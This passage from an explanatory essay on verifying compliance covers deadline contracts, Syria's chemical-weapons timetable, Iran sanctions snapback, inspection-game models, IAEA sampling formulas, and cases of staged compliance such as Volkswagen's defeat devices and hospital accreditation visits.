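| A completion bonus of $5.9 million, with no deadline | −$2.2 million |
| A deadline, and a bonus that falls with the months remaining | $1.5 million |
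| The same, with a 20-month clock that restarts at each major improvement | $1.8 million |

The deadline and bonus together do no better than an ordinary contract until Madsen adds extensions for progress. The consultant earns an extension only by delivering a major improvement, which the firm can value for itself, so this result is consistent with the milestone example. The $300,000 gain does not subtract the cost of designing the contract.

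When the firm can also learn from the project's output, Madsen's deadline starts out hard and becomes softer as performance declines. In an earlier paper on the same problem, Madsen found that the best contract never lets a project run too long but sometimes stops one that was still worth continuing, an error much like a false alarm.

The model fits a consultant better than a regulated company, because nobody pays a regulated company to admit a delay. A verifier can create a similar incentive by reducing the penalty if the company admits early that it will miss a deadline.

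### Syria's chemical weapons

In August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, and Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons under a plan that Russia and the United States drew up. In September the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies the worldwide ban, gave Syria until 1 November to destroy its production equipment and until the middle of 2014 to eliminate everything. In November the OPCW set a date for removing the most dangerous chemicals from the country. A calendar on The Trench, a website about chemical and biological weapons, gives the date for removing most of the others, and the OPCW-UN Joint Mission, which oversaw the operation, gave the dates for destroying the chemicals abroad.

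| Date | What was due | Position on that date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2013 | Destroy production and filling equipment | Done |
| 31 December 2013 | Ship out the most dangerous chemicals | Nothing had left; the first shipment sailed on 7 January |
| 5 February 2014 | Ship out nearly all the other chemicals | Roughly 5% of the total stock had left |
| 31 March 2014 | Destroy the most dangerous chemicals abroad | Destruction had not begun |
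| 27 April 2014 (revised date) | Ship out everything | About 92% had left |
| 30 June 2014 | Destroy all the chemicals abroad | The last shipment had left on 23 June; most of the destruction was still to come |

The news site Rappler reported that Syria met the deadline for its production equipment and that its chemicals were under seal by then. Syria then missed the deadlines for shipping the chemicals, and mainly blamed the danger of driving them through a civil war. In November 2013, according to Rappler, it had asked for armoured vehicles and electronic countermeasures, which Western governments refused to supply because the army could use them against rebels. By late January the UN Secretary-General had reported that Syria had enough equipment for the convoys, and the American ambassador to the OPCW had accused it of bargaining. No one could tell from the missed deadlines alone who was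 right. Syria was also not responsible for every difficulty. The Trench's *Not so dead lines* recounts that countries the United States had hoped would host the destruction declined.

In February Syria proposed to finish shipping out its chemicals by late May. Other governments objected that this was too slow, and Syria accepted the end of April. Nearly a third of the stock had been shipped by 4 March, and almost all of it eight weeks later. Syria said fighting had cut off the last site. The new date came with strong public pressure, so it is hard to say how much the date itself achieved. The verifiers counted chemicals loaded onto foreign ships, which helped because Syria could not easily fake the loading.

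The percentages, however, were shares of the stock that Syria itself had declared. According to UN News' *Syria*, the OPCW had been unable since 2014 to confirm that this declaration was accurate or complete. The government of Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, and its successor opened sites and handed over documents. A January 2026 briefing in the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons* listed 26 declared sites and more than 100 others that may have been involved. Guldogan's *UN hails major breakthrough in efforts to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons legacy* (2026) reports that in May inspectors found dozens of undeclared munitions, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta.

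Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs by September, the first such destruction since 2014. Ibrahim (2026), in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, reported for the Syrian state news agency that on 24 November the head of the OPCW praised Syria's cooperation. Removing about 1,300 tonnes of dangerous chemicals in the 2014 operation was an achievement, but the timetable could not cover weapons that nobody had listed, so an accurate status would have been "declared stock removed".

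### Penalties that need a vote and penalties that do not

Syria faced few consequences for missing the dates. In resolution 2118 (2013), the UN Security Council had decided to impose measures if Syria failed to comply, but in practice imposing them required a new resolution, which Syria's ally Russia could veto. In February 2017, Russia and China vetoed sanctions over chemical attacks in Syria.

For Iran, unlike Syria, the Council had required the countries that wanted more time to find the votes, rather than those that wanted a penalty. Resolution 2231 (2015) provided for lifting UN sanctions as part of the nuclear agreement. Any state still in the agreement could notify the Council of significant non-performance, and the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice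 on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four of fifteen votes. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension also won four, on 26 September, and the sanctions returned the next day.

The return of sanctions was only partly automatic, because someone had to give notice. Iran began exceeding the agreement's limits in 2019, but the three European governments did not give notice until less than two months before the power to restore sanctions expired. Restoring the sanctions also did not get the task completed. Iran, Russia and China rejected the sanctions as illegal, and in October Iran's foreign minister said that a new inspection arrangement, signed weeks earlier, was no longer a basis for cooperation.

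American law has many more cases, in which the late party is a government agency and the verifier is a court. *Compelling Compliance* (Sylvester, 2024) cites a count by the R Street Institute, a think tank, which found that federal agencies missed more than 1,400 deadlines set by Congress between 1995 and 2014, over half of the total. One law required agencies to refuse substandard identity cards from May 2008. By the time Sylvester wrote, officials had postponed the date to May 2025.

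Courts disagree about what to do when an agency misses a deadline set by Congress. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. treats the missed deadline as one factor among several. It once declined to enforce a deadline for generic drug applications because doing so would disturb the agency's priorities. The Tenth Circuit appeals court holds that a judge must order the agency to act. Sylvester favours the Tenth Circuit's rule because Congress has already decided the date, and weighing other factors lets judges excuse almost any delay.

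Congress can also write into the law what happens if an agency misses its deadline, which is called a hammer provision. A 1984 law gave the EPA 32 months to decide whether burying certain hazardous wastes on land was safe, and banned the practice if the agency did not decide in time. A food-labelling law made an agency's proposed rules final if it missed the deadline. These provisions save the cost and delay of a lawsuit. But the default has to be unwelcome enough to make the agency act, and still tolerable to Congress if the agency doesn't act.

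### Do hard dates produce hollow work?

Sylvester objects to hammer provisions because they can lock in bad rules. Agencies are sometimes late through no fault of their own, such as when Congress misjudges how long the work will take. The agency may then rush out a poor rule, or a default that legislators wrote without technical knowledge may take effect. Sylvester therefore prefers court orders. These have a similar weakness, because a court can require an agency to decide but can't dictate the decision. Different orders can also require the same staff. In one case, plaintiffs asked a court to order nine overdue EPA rules, but the court had ordered more than 30 the year before, and the agency had committed its staff to those. Sylvester argues from cases and does not compare the quality of rules issued on time with that of late ones, so it is unclear how often haste makes rules worse.

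Short deadlines explain little of what went wrong in Iran and Syria. The dates in Iran's 2015 road-map applied only to meetings and documents, so later dates would not have required fuller answers about Parchin. Syria shipped out chemical weapons material under firm deadlines but also submitted a false declaration, and more time would not have led the Assad government to declare honestly.

The objection is stronger when the result is hard to test and the company owes the full penalty as soon as it misses the deadline. Suppose a company needs two more months to finish a safety plan properly. Missing the deadline costs $12 million. Handing in a hollow plan on time also costs $12 million if the verifier detects it, but the chance of detection is 50%, so the expected cost is $6 million and the company will hand it in. If the verifier instead charges $1 million for each month of lateness and keeps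 the $12 million fine for hollow work, finishing properly costs $2 million and is cheaper than handing in the hollow plan.

A monthly charge deters stalling only if it exceeds what a month of delay is worth to the party. For the factory with the $10 million filter, a month of delay is worth about $42,000 plus the monthly cost of running the filter. The charge should also apply automatically, because a verifier who must vote on it each month will face the same temptation to extend the deadline as the sponsor in Feng and colleagues' model.

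## How often to inspect, how many items to check and how large the penalty must be

A penalty for token compliance deters only a party that thinks the verifier may find out. Few verifiers can check everyone and everything, so they have to decide how often to inspect, how closely to look, and how large the penalty must be to make up for what they miss.

### The penalty condition

Token compliance saves a party the extra cost of the real work, *c*, but risks the penalty *F*. The chance of being caught is the chance that the verifier inspects at all, *p*, times the detection probability once it does, *d*. Leaving false alarms aside, the real work pays when

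*p* × *d* × *F* ≥ *c*.

Suppose token compliance saves a company $20 million. A $1 million penalty cannot deter it, even if the verifier always inspects and never misses, because the company would still keep $19 million after paying. With a $100 million penalty, *p* × *d* need only be 0.2. The last column of the table assumes that an inspection catches 80% of token performers.

| Penalty | Smallest *p* × *d* that deters | Share of companies to inspect |
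|---|---|---|
| $1 million | None | Impossible |
| $20 million | 1 | Impossible |
| $25 million | 0.8 | 100% |
| $50 million | 0.4 | 50% |
| $100 million | 0.2 | 25% |
| $400 million | 0.05 | 6.25% |

Combining a huge penalty with very few inspections, which seems best from the table, may not work in practice, because a company worth $50 million can't pay $400 million and a court may refuse to impose a penalty that looks out of proportion. *F* is the penalty the company expects to pay, so if it thinks it would win half of all appeals, *F* is half the figure in the law.

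Large penalties also make each false alarm more harmful. If 5% of inspections of honest companies produce a false alarm, *d* − 0.05 replaces *d* in the condition, and the verifier must inspect slightly more often. An honest company then expects to lose about $1.3 million whatever the size of the penalty. With a $50 million penalty, about one honest company in 38 pays it by mistake. With a $400 million penalty, about one in 300 does, but the penalty may ruin that company.

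### What counts as the penalty

A fine is only part of what a token performer can lose. The verifier can also make it do the work after all, which takes away the saving. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, a paper by a German mathematician, models treaty verification this way: a state profits from a violation only if nobody detects it. Compliance then pays if

*p* × *d* ≥ *c*/(*c* + *F*).

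If token compliance saves a party $20 million and the fine is $1 million, the verifier must catch 95% of token performers, which is hard but no longer impossible. With a $100 million fine, it must catch only 17%. A party that is caught still keeps whatever it earned from the delay, so the verifier should charge for that too.

Repeated violations can raise the penalty or the chance of detection. If a law counts each day as a separate violation, a $1 million fine becomes $100 million after 100 days, so the size of the fines in AI laws depends partly on how those laws count violations. Repeated inspection helps most when the saving comes once and the evidence lasts. Suppose a factory saves $20 million by never fitting a filter, and the verifier has a 20% chance of noticing each year. Over five years the chance of detection is 67%, so a penalty of about $30 million is enough to deter the violation.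 If the factory instead saves $20 million every year by leaving the filter switched off, and an inspector can only see whether it is running now, each year's violation must be deterred separately and the penalty must be $100 million. The 67% figure assumes that each inspection has an independent chance of finding the violation. If inspectors skip the same building every year, five inspections are no more likely to find a violation there than one.

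Bad publicity can cost a company more than the fine. In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) study a firm whose income depends on what the public believes about its quality, and a regulator that publishes what its inspections find. They argue that this model fits many settings in which regulators have little power to fine. If a published failure would cost the company $99 million in lost sales, a $1 million fine brings the total penalty to $100 million. This works only if the verifier publishes its findings and customers act on them, so publicity is a weaker deterrent for a company whose product customers can't easily replace.

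The penalty from a sales ban grows with the company's income from the product. If a product earns $1 million a day, a 100-day ban costs the company as much as a $100 million fine, and it also stops the harm. However, a ban hurts customers too, and a company will take the threat less seriously if it expects the verifier to be reluctant to impose one.

### The inspector's side

The penalty condition gives the inspection rate that keeps a party honest. It doesn't show that a verifier will keep inspecting once everyone is honest, since inspections then cost money and find no violations. Game theorists have studied this problem since they began analysing arms control in the 1960s. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later applications to auditing, insurance and environmental regulation.

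The simplest example comes from Avenhaus and concerns ticket inspectors on Munich's public transport. Let *f* be the fare, *b* the fine and *e* the cost of checking one passenger, which is less than the fine. A passenger who pays loses *f*, and one who doesn't loses *pb* on average. If *pb* is below *f*, a passenger who cares only about money never pays, and checking becomes very profitable. If it is above *f*, everyone pays, and the transport company would save money by sending the inspectors home. Neither situation can last. The only stable inspection rate makes the passenger indifferent:

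*p* = *f*/*b*.

A similar argument gives the rate of fare-dodging. A check costs *e* and brings in *b* if the passenger has no ticket. Checking breaks even when the share of passengers without tickets is

1 − *q* = *e*/*b*,

where *q* is the share who pay. If the fare is €3, the fine €60 and the cost of a check €1.50, the company checks 5% of passengers and 2.5% travel free. Game theorists call this a mixed equilibrium, because each side acts unpredictably and neither can gain by changing its own odds. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) shows that the result survives when inspectors sometimes miss a violation: some inspection and some violation both continue.

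Munich's figures roughly matched the formula for *p*. In equilibrium the fines should also have covered the cost of the inspectors, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the fines covered only about half of it. Avenhaus suggests that habitual fare-dodgers recognised the inspectors and got away, and that the inspectors took too little account of differences in when and how often people travel. Under either explanation, the checks were less random than the model assumes.

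Most verifiers don't keep the fines they impose, so suppose that catching a token performer is worth *v* to the verifier, in harm prevented or public credit, and that an inspection costs it *k*. The verifier is indifferent about inspecting when the share of token performers is *k*/(*dv*), and the party is indifferent between token performance and compliance when the probability of inspection is *p* = *c*/(*dF*). If an inspection costs $1 million, a catch is worth $25 million, the detection probability *d* is 80%, token performance saves the party *c* = $20 million and the penalty *F* is $100 million, the verifier inspects 25% of the time and 5% of parties are token performers.

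If the penalty doubles to $200 million, the verifier cuts its inspection rate to 12.5%, which offsets the added deterrence and leaves the share of token performers at 5%. Cheaper inspections would reduce that share, as would giving the verifier more reason to catch token performers.

The verifier can do better by committing in advance. In *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016), the inspector announces a random inspection schedule and has to follow it. The inspection probabilities are the same as before, but the other party now obeys the law for as long as inspections remain, because it can no longer hope that good behaviour will lead the inspector to stop looking. An earlier version of the paper, *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), suggests deciding each inspection with a roulette wheel or another device whose odds can be verified. Choosing whom to inspect this way is ordinary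 practice, unlike punishing companies by lot.

Avenhaus finds that commitment also helps when inspections can raise false alarms. If a state complies with a treaty, the only alarm an inspection can raise is a false one, which harms both sides. An agency that decides case by case whether to verify would therefore stop verifying, and the state would then have reason to cheat. In Avenhaus's model, the agency instead commits to always verifying and announces how strict its test will be. The agency chooses the lowest false-alarm rate at which compliance is at least as good for the state as violation, and the state complies. At exactly that rate the state is indifferent, so a real agency would want a somewhat higher rate.

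Arms-control officials often complain that such models treat states that have signed a treaty as potential cheats. Avenhaus replies that to show a state will comply, one must work out what it would gain by cheating.

### How many items to check

During an inspection, the verifier usually checks a sample. The IAEA (2022) sets out in its safeguards glossary how it decides how many containers of nuclear material to measure. If there are *N* items, the party must falsify at least *D* of them to achieve anything, and the verifier accepts a chance *β* of missing them all, the sample size is

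*n* ≈ *N*(1 − *β*^(1/*D*)),

rounded up. The reasoning is short. If the verifier checks a share *n*/*N* of the items at random, each falsified item escapes with probability 1 − *n*/*N*. All *D* escape with probability of about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*D*, and setting this equal to *β* gives the formula.

The IAEA uses 8 kg of plutonium as the amount that might be enough for a state to make a bomb. Suppose a store has 200 containers that each hold 0.8 kg. A state that wants 8 kg must empty ten of them, and inspectors must check 42 containers to have a 90% chance of finding at least one that is empty. If each container held 8 kg, the state would need to empty only one, and inspectors would have to check 180 for the same chance of detection. The table gives the sample size for the three detection probabilities that the IAEA commonly uses.

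| Items falsified, out of 200 | 90% detection | 50% detection | 20% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 100 | 40 |
| 2 | 137 | 59 | 22 |
| 5 | 74 | 26 | 9 |
| 10 | 42 | 14 | 5 |
| 20 | 22 | 7 | 3 |

Sampling is good at detecting widespread falsification but likely to miss a single important fake. If a company has invented 5% of its test records, checking about 40 or 50 of them will probably expose the falsification, whether there are 200 records or 2,000. If it has faked only the one test that would have stopped a product's release, the verifier has to check nearly every record or know which ones matter most.

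The sample size also affects whether a given penalty is large enough to deter violations. A verifier that visits every year and can impose a $100 million penalty needs only a 20% detection probability to deter a company that would save $20 million by violating, so checking five of the 200 items is enough. With a $25 million penalty, it needs an 80% detection probability, which means checking 30 items. If even one violation would be disastrous, the verifier must be able to catch violations and should not rely on the smaller sample.

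The formula is a close approximation. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that for all cases relevant to nuclear safeguards it gives a sample size at most three items larger than the exact calculation. In the example with ten emptied containers, the exact sample size is 41.

Its assumptions matter more. The verifier must pick items at random, and the party must be unable to swap or repair them after learning which ones the verifier picked. The verifier must also recognise a false item when it checks one. If the instrument detects only 80% of the emptied containers it measures, a sample of 42 gives about an 84% chance of detection instead of 90%.

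A party can exploit this by taking a little from every container. Removing 5% from each of the 200 would also yield 8 kg. Every container in the sample would be short, but only a precise instrument would detect it. The IAEA therefore divides its sample between quick methods that find empty containers and slower ones that find small shortfalls.

The formula also treats all items as equally large. Jaech and Donoho (1989) say in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous* that this is generally untrue to some extent. Suppose ten of the 200 containers hold 1.6 kg and the rest hold 0.8 kg. The average is close to 0.8 kg, so the formula still gives a sample of 42. But a state could get 8 kg by emptying five large containers, and a random sample would need 74 items for a 90% chance of finding at least one of them. A better plan is to check all ten large containers and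 40 of the other 190, which takes 50 checks.

Finally, *N* counts only the items on the list. No sample of Syria's declared chemical weapons in 2014, however large, could have included the rockets that Syria had left off its declaration.

### How soon the inspection must come

An inspection that finds a violation too late may be worthless. *Timely inspection and deterrence* calls the longest acceptable delay the "critical time". For nuclear material, this depends on how long a state would need to turn it into the metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA's estimates assume that the state already has the facilities, has tested the process and has made the other components. They leave out the time for transport and final assembly. The IAEA's 2001 glossary gives a detection goal for each category of material. These goals determined how often inspectors came.

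| Material | Time to convert it | Detection goal in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| Pure compounds of these | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20%, and thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

The goals follow the conversion times only roughly. A state that diverted plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could have finished the bomb's metal parts before the next one. The goals were also looser for states where the IAEA had concluded there was no undeclared material. The agency has since moved towards plans tailored to each state, but the conversion times in its 2022 glossary are unchanged.

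For an ordinary company, the right interval between inspections depends on how quickly token compliance becomes profitable. Suppose it saves the company $20 million a year at a steady rate, the penalty is $5 million, and an inspection always finds it. With one inspection a year, the company keeps $15 million after paying the penalty. If inspections come every three months, it saves $5 million between visits and loses all of it to the penalty. The longest interval that deters token compliance, in years, is the penalty divided by the yearly saving. Avenhaus uses a similar model for facilities that face a thorough inspection at the end of each year and quicker ones in between. If the penalty exceeds a whole year's gain, the quicker inspections are unnecessary and would only add false alarms.

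Evidence can also disappear. If a violation leaves traces for ten days and inspectors come once every 30 days, they have a one-in-three chance of arriving in time, provided that the party can't predict the visit. A party that knows the date can commit the violation the day after the inspectors leave, and the traces will be gone before they return. For some tasks, inspection is useless after a fixed point. For example, if a company must finish a safety test before it releases a product, the verifier needs to inspect before the release.

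### Random or scheduled visits

Whether visits should be predictable depends on what the verifier wants from them. In the model of Varas and colleagues, a firm's quality rises and falls at random, but effort makes high quality more likely. An inspection reveals the firm's quality on that day. The firm makes a full effort only if, at every moment, the next inspection is close enough to matter. If *s* is the time until that inspection, the condition is

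E[*e*^(−(*r* + *λ*)*s*)] ≥ *q*.

E is the average over possible inspection dates, *r* is the rate at which the firm discounts future income, *λ* is how fast quality changes, and *q* is a threshold that rises with the cost of effort. A distant inspection gives the firm little reason to work today, because the quality it builds now may have faded by then.

With scheduled inspections, the firm's incentive is weakest just after a visit. The verifier must set the interval short enough to keep the firm working even then, so the incentive is stronger than necessary for the rest of the cycle. If *r* + *λ* is 1 a year and *q* is 0.5, scheduled inspections must come at least once every 8.3 months. Random inspections with the same chance of a visit every day can average one every 12 months, because the firm's incentive stays constant. A verifier that wants only to make the firm work should therefore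 inspect at random.

Random visits are less useful for learning about the firm, because some come soon after the last one, when the verifier already knows the firm's quality. Varas and colleagues find that fixed intervals are best when the verifier mainly needs information, such as whether an aircraft has developed a fault, and the firm has good reasons of its own to maintain quality. Aircraft normally get scheduled checks every 400 to 600 flight hours, while American restaurants typically face random hygiene inspections, since staff could clean a kitchen the night before a known visit. Field evidence, which the model does not supply, is needed to show how much firms really prepare for known visits in this way.

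When both purposes matter, the best policy combines the two. After an inspection, a firm gets a "holiday", a fixed period with no inspections. When the holiday ends, the verifier inspects some firms immediately and puts the rest in a pool, from which it picks at random regardless of how long each has waited.

The case for random inspections is weaker when an inspection reveals what the party did in the past, because last-minute effort doesn't help a company whose records show that it did nothing for a year. If such inspections always detect a lack of effort, and effort does not affect how long the work lasts, random and scheduled inspections are equally good. If effort does affect how long the work lasts, the better choice depends on whether the party is trying to finish something or to keep something from breaking.

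Suppose a sponsor pays a contractor $1 million a year until it produces an invention. The work takes two years on average, and an idle contractor never finishes. The contractor discounts future money at 10% a year, gets no bonus for the invention, and loses the contract if an inspection shows that it has been idle. Scheduled inspections every 22 months are just enough to keep it working, and so are random inspections that average one every 24 months. About 60% of honest contractors finish before the first scheduled inspection, but some random inspections come earlier. The sponsor therefore pays for an average of 0.67 inspections per project if they are scheduled and one if they are random.

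Suppose an operator earns $1 million a year from a plant if it maintains the plant, or $4 million if it skips the maintenance. A neglected plant breaks down after ten years on average, which ends the income. The operator discounts future income at 10% a year and loses the plant if it fails an inspection. To deter neglect, scheduled inspections must come at least every 3.5 years, but random ones can average one every five years. A scheduled inspection that is years away does little to deter neglect, because the plant may have broken down by then anyway, whereas a random one could come at any time.

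If inspections sometimes miss violations, the verifier has more reason to space visits out, because a second visit soon after the first is unlikely to find anything new. This can make fixed intervals best even for upkeep, or a period without visits followed by random ones if neglect quickly leads to a breakdown. In general, a verifier can reasonably schedule its checks while a factory is building a filter, but should lean towards surprise visits once the factory only has to keep the filter running.

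### Verifiers who cannot commit in advance

All of these timetables assume that the verifier will keep to them. Ahmadzadeh (2026), in *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, asks what happens when the verifier can't promise to do so. In the model, a regulator sets a pollution limit for a firm that knows better than the regulator how cleanly it can operate. The firm reports its ability, and the regulator may pay for an inspection that reveals the truth. There are no fines, and the firm can shut down instead of accepting the limit.

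If the regulator can bind itself to all its promises, it lets the cleanest firms operate under a common limit without inspection, refuses to accommodate the dirtiest, and inspects those in between at random. If an inspection shows that a firm told the truth, the regulator rewards it with a looser limit. The promise of this reward is hard to believe, because once the regulator knows how clean the firm can be, it would prefer a strict limit.

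A regulator that cannot fully commit to an inspection rule does best with a deterministic one, under which some reports always lead to an inspection and others never do. It will follow a random rule only if it is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting, in which case it loses nothing by always inspecting, and firms then have less to gain from lying. Ahmadzadeh's result does not contradict the case for surprise visits, because the rule determines only which reports lead to an inspection, and the firm need not know the date.

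A regulator that can commit to limits but not to inspections can still make its threat to inspect credible. It announces that if a firm's report calls for an inspection and none takes place, the firm will face a limit so strict that it would shut down. The regulator would gain nothing from the shutdown, so it has reason to inspect. Ahmadzadeh compares this regulator to the EPA, which has emission standards fixed in law but can't promise how often it will inspect, because Congress sets its budget each year. A regulator that can commit only to inspections may do worse, because it has to inspect some dirty firms it would rather turn away.

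The model has no fines, so it applies less well to verifiers that can impose them. But *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) also finds that predictable inspections are best in a different setting, where the verifier and the party deal with each other over time and the party is supposed to report its own violations. The verifier inspects at regular intervals but suspends inspections while the party admits that it is not complying, because there is no point in paying to discover what the party has already disclosed.

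Varas and colleagues point out that a verifier with many firms to watch can make a random schedule believable by committing to inspect a certain fraction of them in each period. If it promises to inspect a quarter of 400 factories each year, anyone can count whether it made 100 visits. This is harder for a regulator of a handful of frontier AI developers, because a year without a visit to any of four companies could be due to chance or to the regulator having stopped inspecting. Such a regulator would have to draw lots in front of witnesses or have a minimum number of inspections written into law.

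## Detecting performance put on for the inspection

If a factory owner runs the waste-water plant only during inspections, inspectors will find it running every time, however often they visit. To detect this, the verifier has to measure the same conduct when the party expects to be observed and when it does not, and then test whether the results differ.

### Comparing watched and unwatched conduct

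Suppose a sensor downstream of a factory records an average of 40 units of pollution on inspection days and 60 on other days. Part of that gap may be innocent. Inspectors may come only on weekdays, for example, and the factory may make a dirtier product at weekends. A similar factory under permanent monitoring has no reason to perform on particular days. If its pollution averages 40 units on the same inspection days and 45 on the others, about 5 of the 20 units have an innocent cause and 15 remain to be explained. In symbols, the estimate is

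(*U* − *W*) − (*U*₀ − *W*₀),

where *U* and *W* are the averages on unwatched and watched days at the first factory, and *U*₀ and *W*₀ are the averages at the comparison factory.

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) gives two reasons why verifiers can seldom do this. Usually nobody measures anything on the unwatched days. Inspectors also tend to come when something has gone wrong, such as a leak, so the watched days would be unusual even without an inspection.

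### American air monitors that run one day in six

Zou, an economist, found a case with neither problem. The EPA judges American counties on the amount of fine particles in their air. Measuring these particles usually means collecting filters by hand and sending them to a laboratory, so the EPA lets many sites measure only one day in six. It publishes the year's dates in advance.

The official monitors collected nothing on the other five days, so Zou used a NASA satellite that passes over at about 10:30 each morning and measures how much particles in the air dim the sunlight. The sample covered 1,193 sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, about the difference between weekdays and weekends. It was similar across the five unmonitored days and dropped on the sixth, when the monitors ran.

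The comparisons support Zou's explanation. There was no gap around sites that measured every day, or around more than 800 sites that measured pollutants with no legal limit, mostly on the same calendar. Zou also found that the gap around 490 sites that later closed was about 2.1% while they were open and disappeared after they closed. Pollution rose on what would have been monitoring days and hardly changed on the others, so somebody had apparently been cutting pollution on the days it was measured.

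The gap was small on average, but it exceeded 7% when a county's fine-particle level in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and almost disappeared when the air had recently been clean. Zou takes this as a sign that local governments were involved, since they follow the readings closely and face penalties if the county fails, while factories rarely see last month's results. Local governments were also 10% more likely on monitoring days to issue public warnings, which ask people to drive less and save energy when pollution is high. However, Zou estimates that the monitoring calendar influenced only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so they explain little of the gap. The satellite measures a ten-kilometre square of air at one moment in the day and cannot show which factory or official was responsible.

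### Hospitals during accreditation visits

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, inspects them without warning every 18 to 36 months. Each inspection takes a week, and the staff know about it once it begins, according to AcademyHealth, a health research organisation. A hospital that loses its accreditation may have to close.

Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, examined whether patients fared differently during the weeks of inspection visits. They used records from Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers older people. According to Fierce Healthcare's *The upside of surprise Joint Commission surveys*, the sample covered admissions to 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012, during the visit and in the three weeks before and after it. Healthcare Dive reported that 7.03% of patients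 admitted during a visit died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the other weeks. After adjustment, the death rate was 1.5% lower in relative terms for patients admitted during a visit.

The fall was larger in major teaching hospitals, from 6.41% to 5.93%. The adjusted difference was 0.38 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.74, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. Healthcare Dive reports that about 3,600 fewer patients might die if these hospitals kept up the same vigilance all year.

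The inspectors could not have seen this difference, because they are only there for the visit. Their checklist would not have revealed it either. Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny* that the effect did not seem related to what inspectors concentrate on, such as infections caught in hospital. Rates of pressure ulcers and non-fatal cardiac arrests did not change, according to Medical Xpress' *Hospital patients less likely to die when accreditation surveys are underway* (2017).

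Hospitals do not seem to have lowered mortality by turning away sicker people. According to The Rheumatologist, the number of admissions, the diagnoses and the procedures were similar in visit weeks. But nobody knows what the staff did differently. Jena called a visit "an enormous fire drill", and people may concentrate harder when someone is watching, in a way they could not sustain for a year. A gap of this kind therefore does not prove token compliance. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient mortality drops during inspections*, the Joint Commission responded by urging hospitals to work out what they do differently during a visit and do it every week.

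### Volkswagen's diesel cars

There was no such doubt about Volkswagen, which eventually admitted what it had done. Before selling a car in the United States, a manufacturer must show that it meets the emission limits in a laboratory test, where the car runs on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognise those sequences, according to the statement of facts the company agreed with the US Department of Justice. During a test, the car kept its nitrogen oxides within the limit. On the road, it weakened the emission controls and sometimes emitted 35 times the limit. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the EPA's list of the clues the software used, including steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure.

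Researchers at West Virginia University made the independent measurement with a portable instrument they carried in the cars. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, had hired them to test three diesel models on Californian roads. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported the results without naming the cars. *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016) later identified them.

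| Car | Nitrogen oxides in the laboratory | Nitrogen oxides on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | About half the limit | 15–35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | Just over a third of the limit | 5–20 times the limit |
| BMW | No data | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on a hilly route |

The researchers also ran the portable instrument alongside the laboratory's own equipment on the Passat to check that the instrument had not caused the difference.

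Official testing continued after a model went on sale. Manufacturers had to retest cars that customers were using, and the EPA tested a few dozen vehicles a year in its own laboratory. Neither programme found a problem, according to *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015), a briefing for the US Congress. Yacobucci concludes that only a non-standard test could have exposed the software.

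The road results showed a problem but not its cause. Thompson and colleagues warned that three cars could not support conclusions about other models. Volkswagen then spent more than a year offering explanations and repairs. In the agreed statement, the company admitted that supervisors had decided to hide the software "while appearing to cooperate". It told regulators and customers that a software update in about 2014 would improve the cars. The update also used the angle of the steering wheel to recognise tests more accurately, since the wheel isn't turned when a car is tested on rollers.

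Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall in December 2014. California's regulator had been asking increasingly specific questions and running further tests of its own, and in September 2015 the company's engineers admitted the truth. The Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* puts US sales of the cars at about 590,000.

### Reports that fall just under the limit

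Even when a verifier has only the numbers that a party reports about itself, those numbers can reveal a problem if the party is rewarded for reaching a particular threshold. China's central government graded 113 cities partly on their number of "blue-sky days", on which an air pollution index was no higher than 100. A city earned full marks for air quality if more than 85% of its days qualified. A city with an index of 101 therefore had a reason to report 99 instead, and the change was unlikely to attract attention.

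Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, looked for signs of this in ten years of daily figures. To illustrate their method with invented data, suppose a city reports a whole-number pollution level each day and gets credit for every day at 100 or below. The table counts its reports near the limit over several years.

| Reported level | Days expected from a smooth pattern | Days reported |
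|---|---|---|
| 81–85 | 44 | 44 |
| 86–90 | 42 | 42 |
| 91–95 | 40 | 40 |
| 96–100 | 38 | 58 |
| 101–105 | 36 | 16 |
| 106–110 | 34 | 34 |
| 111–115 | 32 | 32 |

The test then has five steps.

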